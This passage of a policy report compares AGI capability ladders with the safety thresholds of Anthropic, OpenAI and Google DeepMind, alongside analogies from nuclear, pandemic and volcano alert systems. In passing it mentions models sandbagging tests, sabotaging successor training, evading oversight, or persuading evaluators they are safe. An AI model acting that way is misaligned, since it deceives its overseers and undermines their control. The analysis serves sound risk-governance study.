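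If the error on that index roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true factor was above two. That is too low to record a milestone on a ladder, but it is ample reason for precautions if missing a crossing would be much worse than a false alarm. Outsiders can't calculate this much better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

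In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. By then the faster progress had been going on for about a year, so Anthropic had made roughly as much progress as it used to make in two years. If a company waits for a year of data and then takes eleven weeks to analyze it, more than 14 months pass before it starts building safeguards.

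Anthropic's threshold includes expected progress, so the company could act without waiting for a full year at twice the old speed if its researchers have good reason to predict one. But people at the company can disagree about a forecast, and outsiders may not see the evidence behind it.

#### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold requires progress to have sped up "substantially" but gives no factor, and the company can judge this partly from its own pace. If an index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate for a year, the company could reasonably conclude that it had not reached the threshold. But the index would be a lagging indicator, so it couldn't show that the rate would stay the same the next year.

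The acceleration threshold could also serve as an early warning for the automation threshold, much as High does for Critical at OpenAI. Google DeepMind recommends SL3 security at the acceleration threshold, one level below what it recommends for full automation. It expects the speed-up to come from models built into a company's workflows, so a thief who took only the weights would gain less. But AI progress would by then be faster than usual, so the company would have less time to move from SL3 to SL4 than past trends suggest.

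#### Measuring researchers instead of waiting for models

A company could also measure how much AI speeds up its researchers. Cotra explains that this effect should be much larger than the speed-up in overall progress, because models improve through both more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its usual rate, better methods have to provide all the extra progress. If each normally contributes half, progress in methods has to triple to double the total, since 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, their progress has to speed up by a factor of 2.5.

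Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so making them work faster helps only to a limited extent. In Cotra's simple model, labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, and doubling the pace of discovery requires four times as much labor. To improve methods two to three times as fast, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra thinks the figure may now be nearer ten, because good ideas become harder to find as research advances. Anthropic's staff informally estimated that internal models made them about 12 times as productive.

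These numbers depend heavily on the model, and people may misjudge their own productivity. A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning similar research tasks to staff with and without its newest AI. If it feared a doubling of overall progress, it might start building safeguards when AI doubled its researchers' speed and require the safeguards to be running by the time AI quadrupled it. The tasks would have to reflect real research, including slow parts such as deciding which experiment to run. But the company could repeat the trial for each new model without waiting a year to see how quickly later models improved.

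## How many levels and how many domains

A safety policy divides the dangers of AI into domains, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and sets thresholds for each. It does this because filters, monitoring and secure data centers protect against different dangers and take different amounts of time to build. By contrast, the best-known AGI ladders give a system one overall result.

The table shows the number of domains and levels in the main ladders and the latest policies. OpenAI appears twice among the policies because its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and Europe, divides risks differently from its Preparedness Framework.

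| Scale | Domains | Levels | Result or number of thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | none for the general rating | 6 | one general level |
| OpenAI's five stages | none | 5 | one level |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 10 abilities | none | one percentage |
| Burnell and colleagues | 10 faculties | none | ten percentiles |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 3 | 2 in each | 6 thresholds |
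| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 4 | 3 in each, but none for manipulation | 9 tiers |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 4 | 1 to 3 in each | 7 thresholds |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3 | 1 or 2 in each | 4 thresholds |

The table groups Anthropic's four thresholds by subject because Anthropic does not sort them into domains. None of the four is specifically about cyberattacks, which the other two companies track.

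### Why each harm needs its own trigger

A ladder has few levels because people have to remember them. Rating a system on ten abilities, with six levels for each, would allow more than 60 million possible results (6¹⁰), which is too many to use as milestones.

The safeguards a threshold should trigger depend on who would cause the harm. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concern human attackers, but another concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage themselves, for instance by interfering with the training of their successors. Filtering customers' questions helps prevent weapons misuse but doesn't stop a model from sabotaging code inside the company. For automated research, Anthropic recommends safeguards that would stop even a company's own chief executive from misusing its models.

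The tests differ as well, since a trial in a biology laboratory can't show whether a model can break into a computer network.

Even the same level can require different safeguards in different domains. When a model reaches High, OpenAI requires the following:

| Domain | Security against theft | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | yes | before outside release | not listed |
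| Cybersecurity | yes | before outside release | for large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | yes | not listed | not listed |

Two commentaries question the gaps in the last column. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* asks why a model that might be dangerous in biology or self-improvement need not meet the requirements against misalignment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* tentatively favors applying them to internal use of models at High in self-improvement. OpenAI may also require a report on these safeguards for a model at High in any domain if it can act for long periods without direction, but the second commentary says it is unclear when this would apply. The criticism is reasonable, because a model with unintended aims could use any dangerous ability. A company can have separate triggers and still require some safeguards in every domain, as OpenAI already does with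 security.

Google DeepMind recommends the same security level for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, but gives a different reason for each. The level, which it calls 2+, is RAND's second security level with added protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. The people who would gain the most help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal a model. States might want to steal a model that is good at cyberattacks, but defenders can also automate their work. Manipulation causes harm more slowly, and society has ways to resist it. If one reason proved wrong, Google DeepMind could raise the recommended level for that danger alone.

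### How an average hides a dangerous ability

Suppose two models each average 60 out of 100 over ten domains. One scores 60 in every domain. The other scores 56 in nine domains and 96 in cybersecurity:

(9 × 56 + 96) / 10 = 60.

| Way of combining the scores | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 60 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 60 | 56 |
| Highest score | 60 | 96 |

A ladder based on the average score gives the two models the same rank. A ladder that requires adequate performance in every domain ranks the uneven model slightly lower, because it is weaker in nine domains. A safeguard trigger set at a cybersecurity score of 90 fires only for the uneven model.

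A company could not solve this problem by setting a low threshold on the average. A model that scored 90 in cybersecurity and zero in the other nine domains would average only 9. To catch every model that scored 90 in any domain, the company would have to set the threshold at 9, which nearly every model would reach.

The average is still a reasonable choice for a ladder, because being bad at music counts against calling a model generally intelligent, even though it doesn't make the model any less useful to a hacker.

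Each domain needs its own threshold, because a score of 90 on a biology test may indicate much more or much less danger than a 90 on a cybersecurity test. A company therefore can't apply a single threshold to a model's highest score across all domains.

### The case for fewer domains

If abilities rose together, a company could test general capability and use the result to predict most other abilities. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found evidence that they do. It applied principal component analysis, which finds the few underlying dimensions that best account for a set of scores, to standard benchmark results from dozens of publicly available models. One dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores, and three accounted for about 97%.

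A single general score could still miss dangerous capabilities in particular domains, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose scores in each domain have a standard deviation of 15 points across models, and general capability explains 80% of the variance. The unexplained part then has a standard deviation of 15 × √0.2, or about 6.7 points. If it follows a bell curve, a model has about a 2% chance of scoring at least 13 points above the level predicted by its general capability in any one domain. Over ten domains with independent errors, the chance of at least one score that far above the predicted level is about 21%.

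The 80% figure may also be too high for the models that companies now need to assess. A study that includes both weak and strong models will find a large general factor partly because the models differ so much overall. In the calculation, general capability accounts for 180 of the 225 units of variance, and other differences account for the remaining 45. Among leading models alone, the variance in general capability might be a quarter as large, or 45 units. If the variance from other differences stayed the same, general capability would explain half the total.

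Cost is a more practical reason to keep the list of domains short. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and addressed only biology. Anthropic had to test less often to give its staff time to improve the tests. Companies also save work by combining subjects:

- OpenAI uses biology tests to judge the whole chemical and biological domain, because biological threats could be more severe.
- Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. For now it tests only AI research, which is easier to assess and probably suits current models best.
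- Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treated misalignment as an exploratory area apart from its four main domains. In 2026, the company merged it with automated AI research.

More domains also mean more false alarms. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of setting off each trigger, and the errors are independent, three triggers give a 14% chance of at least one false alarm and ten give a 40% chance. But each false alarm would activate only one domain's safeguards, so it would do less harm than a false alarm on a single trigger that activates all of them.

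### Uneven abilities and specialized training

A general score works worst for a model with one unusual strength, which may be the model that needs a safeguard. Large differences between abilities are common. GPT-5, for example, earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three distinct factors, which it identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling.

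Developers can also deliberately make a model unusually strong in one domain. AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any person but can't hold a conversation. In August 2026, OpenAI applied its strictest research security to Astra and to "cyber models", which suggests that it trains or adapts some models specifically for cybersecurity. If such training raised a model's cybersecurity score from 56 to 96 and left its nine other scores unchanged, the average of the ten would rise by only 4 points. General capability can help a company choose which models to test, but specialized training is a reason to run the domain tests even when the general score has hardly changed.

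Abilities can also be uneven within a domain. In biology, AI helped novices far more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. A company that relies on biology tests for its whole chemical and biological domain could miss a model with specialized training in chemistry.

A company can't test every subject separately, so it needs a rule for when to stop dividing domains. It could separate two dangers if they need different safeguards, or if a model could plausibly be good at one and bad at the other. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it divided its "model autonomy" domain in 2025. It gave self-improvement its own domain because both the danger and the tests were distinct. It moved two other parts of the old domain to a list of research subjects: acting alone for long periods, and surviving and replicating without help.

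### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added manipulation

OpenAI's research list covers dangers that do not yet meet the company's five criteria for tracking a domain. It also includes sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it would in real use, and undermining safeguards.

The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion and would have rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and did not put it on the research list. It said that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole and that the risks do not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the measures the company would use instead, including rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying,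 and investigations of influence operations.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) includes interviews with critics of the decision. Oren Etzioni, founder of TrueMedia, which offers tools to fight AI-manipulated content, called the decision a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children or people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks from their frameworks just as their systems came close to posing them.

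*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects in more detail. OpenAI does not say which criterion persuasion fails, but the post infers that it must be the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. It argues that this would be a weak reason for excluding the most persuasive models, because people whom a model has persuaded may not want to change their minds back, and a sufficiently persuasive model might even convince its evaluators that it was safe.

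Other observers supported OpenAI. A safety researcher anonymously told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than a biological attack or a cyberattack. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also endorses the removal, despite some concern about manipulation and deception. Persuasion can be beneficial too. In research from Cornell and MIT, conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A high score on a persuasion test therefore doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but the same is true in biology, where knowledge that helps someone develop a vaccine may also help someone make a weapon.

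Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation. It applies to models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in certain high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably lead to severe harm. They said the threshold put into practice the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people. The current framework still calls the threshold exploratory and does not list the high-stakes situations, so outsiders can't tell when a model would reach it.

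The two companies' views differ less than their lists do. Both expect society to provide some of the defense and consider methods for assessing the risk immature. A provisional threshold still seems better than none, because it gives testers a reason to look for the ability in each new model. OpenAI could have kept persuasion on its research list, which is partly for risks that the company can't yet measure rigorously.

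OpenAI has since included manipulation in its other policy, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The framework covers influence operations and election interference but has no tiers for them, and OpenAI still thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The framework exists to meet legal requirements, so OpenAI probably added manipulation more because of the law than because its view of the risk changed.

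The severity standard also affects which domains a company tracks. The newer document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. A danger can meet that standard and still fall far short of the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars that the Preparedness Framework requires.

A company that drops a domain should say which criterion the domain fails and what evidence would lead the company to restore it. OpenAI did neither when it dropped persuasion, which made it harder to answer the suspicion that it was changing its standards to suit itself.

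### How many levels each domain needs

A scale for triggering safeguards needs a separate level only where the company will do something different. OpenAI's first framework had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI removed the lower two in 2025 because they did not affect its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* describes this as a loss because the levels helped outsiders discuss how dangerous a model was. Its author had rated GPT-4 Turbo at about 2.1 in cybersecurity and 1.5 in persuasion, on a scale from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical). Such comparisons are useful, but published test scores can support them without levels that require no action.

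In OpenAI's legal framework, the top two tiers for weapons and cyberattacks closely match High and Critical, and the tier below them includes models that help little more than public information does.

#### Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels

Google DeepMind added two lower levels in April 2026, and these do require action. A *Tracked Capability Level* (TCL) marks a capability that could lead to significant but not severe harm. One TCL covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, and applies to models that might evade oversight and undermine human control.

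A TCL marks a less harmful capability that a model already has, whereas an alert threshold warns that a model may soon reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Suppose the company classes an attack that kills 50 people as significant and one that kills 5,000 as severe. A model that can already help with the smaller attack has reached the TCL. A model that may soon be able to help with the larger one has reached the alert threshold for the CCL.

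Before generally releasing a model at a TCL or a CCL, Google DeepMind has to judge whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. At a CCL, it must also produce a safety case, an argument that others can examine for why the severe risk is acceptably low. For a model at the stealth TCL, the company periodically reassesses the risk, including the risk from using the model for sensitive work inside Google. If that risk is too high, the company adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

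*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the GovAI team, welcomes the new levels because they let the company manage a risk before it becomes severe. But it notes that the TCL and the CCL for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which the framework does not explain. Testers can measure whether a model helps a novice with a laboratory task, but to tell these two levels apart they would have to predict how much harm an attack would do. Google DeepMind could clarify the difference by stating a number of deaths for each level or by naming different kinds of weapon. The review also finds the stealth level vague and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

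#### Anthropic's shared levels

Google DeepMind has lower levels in only two of its four domains. Anthropic originally used the same AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for every danger and promised to define the tests for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one.

The dangers did not fit these shared levels. At first, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. By October 2024, Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it first considered, did not require them, so it made the threshold a checkpoint for further testing. It also began to match safeguards to specific capabilities. In March 2025, it dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Anthropic reached that conclusion from writing and applying the policy,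 not from an experiment, but it is what one would expect if abilities develop unevenly.

Separate thresholds let a company add safeguards in each domain when they are needed, whereas a shared level can make some of them too early or too late. Suppose models become dangerous in biology in one year, in cybersecurity the next year, and in AI research the year after that. If a shared level takes effect when biology becomes dangerous, the company has to add safeguards for AI research two years before it needs them. If the level takes effect only when AI research becomes dangerous, the company has no safeguards for biology during the two years before that.

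In March 2025, Anthropic replaced its old promise with a commitment to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. But a new kind of danger could appear while the safeguards stayed the same, so a company should also review the list on a fixed schedule. Google DeepMind does this at least once a year.

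## Whether one scale can do both jobs

Anthropic's early safety levels used one scale for several dangers. A more ambitious design would use one scale for both progress and danger, so that reaching "Expert AGI" would mark a milestone and also require additional safeguards. AI companies have attached consequences to general labels at least twice, and other fields have decades of experience with similar designs.

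### The case for one scale

A single scale would be easier to learn. At present, a legislator who wants to follow AI has to know what Competent, High, ASL-3 and CCL mean, and which company uses which term. With one scale, the same few names would appear in news stories, safety policies and laws.

A single scale would also draw attention to danger when people are most interested in AI. Astra's launch involved two labels, AGI and Critical, and someone could follow the whole argument about AGI without hearing that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity.

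The possible savings on testing are a weak argument for a shared scale. Few organizations could afford two laboratory trials like Active Site's, one to record progress and one to decide on safeguards, but two scales can use the results of the same trial.

A better argument for a shared scale is that it would discourage boasting. An executive can now announce AGI without committing the company to anything. If the announcement obliged the company to add safeguards, executives would think harder before making it. The company also could not tell customers that its model was a historic advance while telling regulators that nothing important had changed.

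### The case for two

Describing progress and triggering safeguards require different amounts of evidence. Suppose 100 models each have a 20% chance of having some dangerous ability. A company that adds safeguards whenever the chance is at least 1% would add them to all 100. If the same threshold were used to decide which models to list in the historical record as having the ability, all 100 would be listed, about 80 of them wrongly. With a 50% threshold for both, none would be listed, and about 20 dangerous models would have no safeguards.

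A single scale can do both jobs when progress and danger concern the same ability, provided each level has two statuses, "possible" and "confirmed". Safeguards would start at "possible", and only "confirmed" levels would enter the historical record. OpenAI did roughly this within cybersecurity when it announced in August that it could not rule out Critical and in September that Astra had reached it. Two statuses would not be enough for a general ladder, because a model can be far more dangerous in one domain than its overall level suggests.

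Attaching consequences to a scale can also distort its measurements. Once a pause or a payment depends on a verdict, people have a reason to influence it, and the verdict becomes less useful as a description. A shared scale has the advantage of discouraging false claims of progress, but the same consequences also discourage true admissions of danger.

### One name for models and safeguards

Anthropic's original AI Safety Levels had a milder form of this problem. "ASL-3" could mean a class of models or the safeguards those models needed. In October 2024, Anthropic limited the term to the safeguards and introduced separate Capability Thresholds for what a model can do. It also began writing separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards.

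The change proved useful seven months later, when Anthropic took its precaution with Claude Opus 4. Under the old terms, calling Opus 4 an ASL-3 model would have implied a finding that Anthropic had not made. With separate terms for safeguards and capabilities, the company could apply ASL-3 safeguards early while saying that the model's capability was still uncertain.

#### Thresholds as a way to build agreement

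The thresholds still had more than one purpose after the split. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, has said that the old policy was meant to recommend what the whole world should do to make AI safe, give the public a way to assess Anthropic's risks, and push Anthropic's staff to build safeguards quickly.

It did the last of these best. Anthropic says the policy made safeguards a requirement for launching models and spurred its work on classifiers. Karnofsky adds that a public goal backed by leadership helped the company coordinate departments that had other priorities.

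The thresholds did much less to create agreement about risk. Anthropic had hoped that by the time models reached the highest thresholds, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help with safeguards that no company could build alone. It reports "some of this effect" but says the idea largely failed. Models approached the thresholds without clearly passing them, so Anthropic was itself unsure and could not make a strong case to others.

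That failure is only moderate evidence against combining the two jobs. Anthropic also blames a political climate that had come to favor competitiveness over safety, and the same climate would have affected a separate scale for informing the public. But a separate scale could have required stronger evidence, while the safety thresholds had to be low enough for Anthropic to act in time.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave each purpose its own document or section. The policy now has a separate section for industry recommendations. Every three to six months, the company publishes Risk Reports that describe how dangerous its models are. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for its own work, such as finding jailbreaks more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program. Anthropic grades its progress on these goals but does not promise to stop if it misses them.

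#### Pressure on the people who assess a model

Karnofsky also describes how the heavy consequences of crossing a threshold affected assessment. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Many people understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once models crossed them. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much.

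Finding that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result.

This testimony comes from one insider who had argued for changing the policy, so it can't show how much the pressure affected any decision. It is better evidence that the pressure existed, since a company gains little when a senior employee admits it.

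Separating the ladder from the trigger would protect only the ladder from this pressure, because the trigger would still have consequences. To protect the trigger as well, a company can begin with consequences it can accept, such as more testing, and give outsiders the evidence they need to challenge its verdict.

Anthropic's current policy still attaches a heavy consequence to classifying a model as "highly capable", which means that it meets the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The judgments of whether the model is highly capable and whether the lead is significant could therefore come under pressure,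 and outsiders would have trouble checking either.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI contract

For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft tied money and legal rights to the word AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI by performance at economically valuable work.

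That definition was a poor basis for a contract. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* calls the clause "neither concrete nor easily observable" and asks whether anyone could measure such performance without deploying a system in the real world. It was also unclear whose judgment would count. The title of VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI* indicates that the decision once belonged to the board of the company building the system.

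The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement between the parties set a numerical test instead, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The number was more precise, but the test was the *ability* to generate the profits, so someone would still have had to forecast them.

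In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use.

| Date of terms | Who or what determined AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
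| 2019 | OpenAI, later specifically its board | Microsoft's license, which covered only earlier technology |
| 2023, as reported | ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's declaration, verified by a panel | OpenAI's revenue payments, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to confidential research methods, which would end by 2030 in any case |
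| April 2026 | nobody | nothing in the announced terms |

The 2025 terms had already reduced what was at stake, because Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived. But a great deal of money still depended on the verdict. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had revenue of $30 billion a year and owed Microsoft 20% of it. If the panel had reached its verdict a year earlier, OpenAI would have kept $6 billion that would otherwise have gone to Microsoft.

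Attaching consequences to a level can bias the judgment of whether a system has reached it, in either direction. OpenAI had a financial reason to find that its systems had reached AGI, while Anthropic had a reason to find that its models had not reached the next thresholds. An independent panel reduces this risk, but with billions of dollars at stake, OpenAI and Microsoft would still have had reason to contest who sat on it and what AGI meant.

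OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft's license would last through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. Willison read this as the end of the clause, as did The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

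The new terms suggest that the contract never needed a measure of intelligence. Investors wanted to know how much they would receive and for how long, and the new terms specify this with a cap and two dates. Although the $100 billion figure made sense as a description of their return, it was a strange way to describe AI. Anyone who wants to attach a consequence to a general level of AI capability should first check whether a date, a sum of money or a specific ability would work better.

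Without the clause, Greg Brockman was freer to talk in September about the AGI era, because doing so wouldn't start a dispute over payments. Defenders of a single scale would point out that his remark also carried less weight as a result.

### What other fields have done

#### Nuclear accidents

The nuclear industry uses separate scales to describe events and to trigger emergency responses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event is. It has seven levels, from anomaly to major accident, and each is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The IAEA warns against using INES to decide on an emergency response.

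Plants use emergency classes for that. The United States has four: Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plant operators to be able to declare the right class within 15 minutes of seeing that conditions meet it. They then have 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities.

The 2011 accident at Fukushima illustrates the difference in timing. By the evening of March 12, a day after the earthquake, Japan's government had ordered people within 20 kilometers of the plant to leave. Its nuclear regulator first rated the accident at INES Level 4, then raised the rating to Level 5 on March 18 and to Level 7 only on April 12. The late rating did not delay the evacuation, because the evacuation order did not depend on it.

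An AI company cannot closely copy nuclear plants' emergency classes. Plant operators have instruments that show temperature, pressure and radiation, and engineers know which readings come before a radioactive release. No comparable instrument shows that a model can help someone make a weapon. INES also rates events that have happened, whereas an AGI ladder rates abilities that may never cause harm.

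#### The 2009 influenza pandemic

In 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) used a single scale of six pandemic phases both to describe how a new influenza virus was spreading and to tell countries which stage of their plans to begin. Phase 6 required sustained community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions but did not require the disease to be severe.

The WHO raised the phase to 4 on April 27, to 5 on April 29 and to 6 on June 11. Before the move to Phase 6, several governments urged it to consider severity, partly because their own plans called for costly measures at that phase. Some countries' vaccine contracts also took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic. The virus was milder in most people than many planners had feared, and critics accused the WHO of exaggerating.

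A review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg found the WHO's pandemic phases needlessly complex and recommended simplifying them. In 2013 the WHO separated its description of the global situation from national action, so that each country would decide what to do based on its own risk assessment.

Generality in an AI model is like geographic spread in a virus. A virus can reach every continent and still be mild, and a model can be competent at thousands of tasks without helping anyone build a weapon. But while doctors learned within months how severe the 2009 flu virus was by treating patients, an AI company may never see the attack it worries about, and so may never learn whether its alarm was false.

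#### Terrorism alerts

In 2002 the United States introduced a five-color scale for the risk of terrorism, from green (low) to red (severe). A single national color both described the threat and set the level of protective measures that federal agencies were to adopt. The public saw the same color but usually learned little about what the threat was or how to respond.

The national terrorism threat level never fell below yellow, the middle color. An official who lowered it would have risked blame for any later attack, while leaving it in place had no obvious downside for them. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the colors with alerts that describe a particular threat, recommend actions and expire on a stated date unless the department extends them.

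AI companies could put expiry dates on precautions, as terrorism alerts do, and renew them only on current evidence. They should not apply an expiry date to the capability itself, because a model keeps its abilities after a terrorist plot would have ended, and people usually find ways to get more out of it. Secrecy is also a bigger problem in counterterrorism, because plotters can read an alert and change their plans.

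#### Volcanoes

The US Geological Survey uses two alert scales for volcanoes, which often move together. One, from Normal to Warning, covers hazards to people on the ground. The other, from green to red, covers ash that could damage aircraft. In early May 2018, lava from Kīlauea in Hawaii was destroying houses but producing little ash at the heights where airliners fly. The ground scale was at Warning, its highest level, and the aviation scale was at orange, its second highest. The Survey raised the aviation scale to red on May 15, when there was more ash.

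Under both scales, local officials decide whether to evacuate. An alert may therefore lead to no action if nobody has decided in advance what each level should trigger. On November 18, 2019, New Zealand's monitoring agency raised the alert for the volcanic island Whakaari to Level 2, the highest level for a volcano that is not erupting. The scale was purely descriptive and had worked as designed, but no rule tied access to the alert level, and tour companies kept taking visitors to the island. When the volcano erupted on December 9, 47 people were there, and 22 of them died.

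An AI company owns the models it rates, profits from them and can stop them, while volcanologists have no such stake in a volcano or control over it. The company's ratings therefore need more outside scrutiny than a volcano observatory's, but the company also has more options, such as pausing a training run.

### A general measure that only starts more tests

Linking two scales can avoid both the gap left by the Whakaari alert and the WHO's problem. The general measure only identifies which models need closer testing. Tests for specific dangers then determine which safeguards are necessary.

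METR's template for companies behind the leading developers has this structure. Its General Capability Threshold consists of scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, set below the best results of early 2024. A company can skip the more intensive evaluations only if its model meets three conditions:

- It scores below the general threshold on every test.
- It also scores below separate thresholds on cheap tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
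- It has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

If a model fails any of these conditions, the company has to test it thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, and the results determine its safeguards. The last condition matters because a model trained on genetic sequences could be dangerous in biology and still do badly on a mathematics test.

Under the template, crossing the general threshold triggers tests. Before training a leading model further, the company must also argue that the next step won't cross a danger threshold without the necessary protections, and a third party must approve that argument. The general measure can therefore delay training, but it doesn't by itself require any particular safeguard.

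Magic, an AI coding company, adopted a simpler screen in its 2024 policy. Once a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the company would have to put a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations in place before much further development or public release. That threshold was close to what the best models could do at the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of them, scored 48.8%, according to METR's template.

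A programming test is a reasonable screen for cyberattacks and automated AI research. It is a worse screen for biological weapons, which METR says Magic's policy listed as a potential concern. Its usefulness also depended on how well programming ability would track the other dangers in future models, which nobody could know in 2024.

The European Union screens general-purpose models by the computing power used to train them. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as having high-impact capabilities, and its developer must notify the European Commission. The developer can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold.

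This threshold triggers security duties as well as tests, but it leaves the choice of particular safeguards to later assessment. Improvements after training can make a model more capable while adding little to its total number of operations. The power to include models below the threshold partly addresses this problem.

The more recent *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (Microsoft, December 2026) uses a model's rank to trigger tests. It calls for mandatory government testing before the release of "frontier-defining" models, because their capabilities may be new and their risks poorly understood. It separately asks for a debate on whether to prohibit the most dangerous capabilities, so any ban would depend on a specific ability rather than the model's rank.

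A threshold based on rank stays current without anyone revising a score. Used alone, though, it would miss lower-ranked models that still need safeguards. If this year's best model needs safeguards against misuse, a model that matches it next year will need them too, even if ten others are more capable by then.

#### How sensitive a screen must be

Screening models with a quick test saves money, but the screen is worth using only if it misses few dangerous models. To illustrate the savings with mostly invented numbers, suppose a regulator oversees 50 new models a year. A full test costs $2 million per model, and a quick general test costs $20,000. Fully testing every model would cost $100 million. Giving all 50 the quick test and fully testing only the ten it flags would cost $21 million, saving $79 million.

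Now suppose that missing a dangerous model causes an expected loss of $3 billion. This is the yearly figure that followed from the median forecast of outbreak risk, on the assumption that AI doubles it. If full tests would have caught every dangerous model and safeguards would have prevented the loss, the screen is worthwhile only if the chance that any one of the 40 skipped models is dangerous is below

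$79 million / (40 × $3 billion) ≈ 1 in 1,500.

A regulator that sees 40 models a year could not demonstrate a rate that low from experience. It would have to set the screening threshold far below the level at which anyone expects danger, and add rules such as METR's for specialized training. If this sent 20 models to full tests instead of ten, the extra tests would cost only $20 million.

A screen of this kind makes little difference to a leading developer, because every major new model will exceed its threshold. It is more useful to smaller companies, and to governments that have to choose which of many models to examine.

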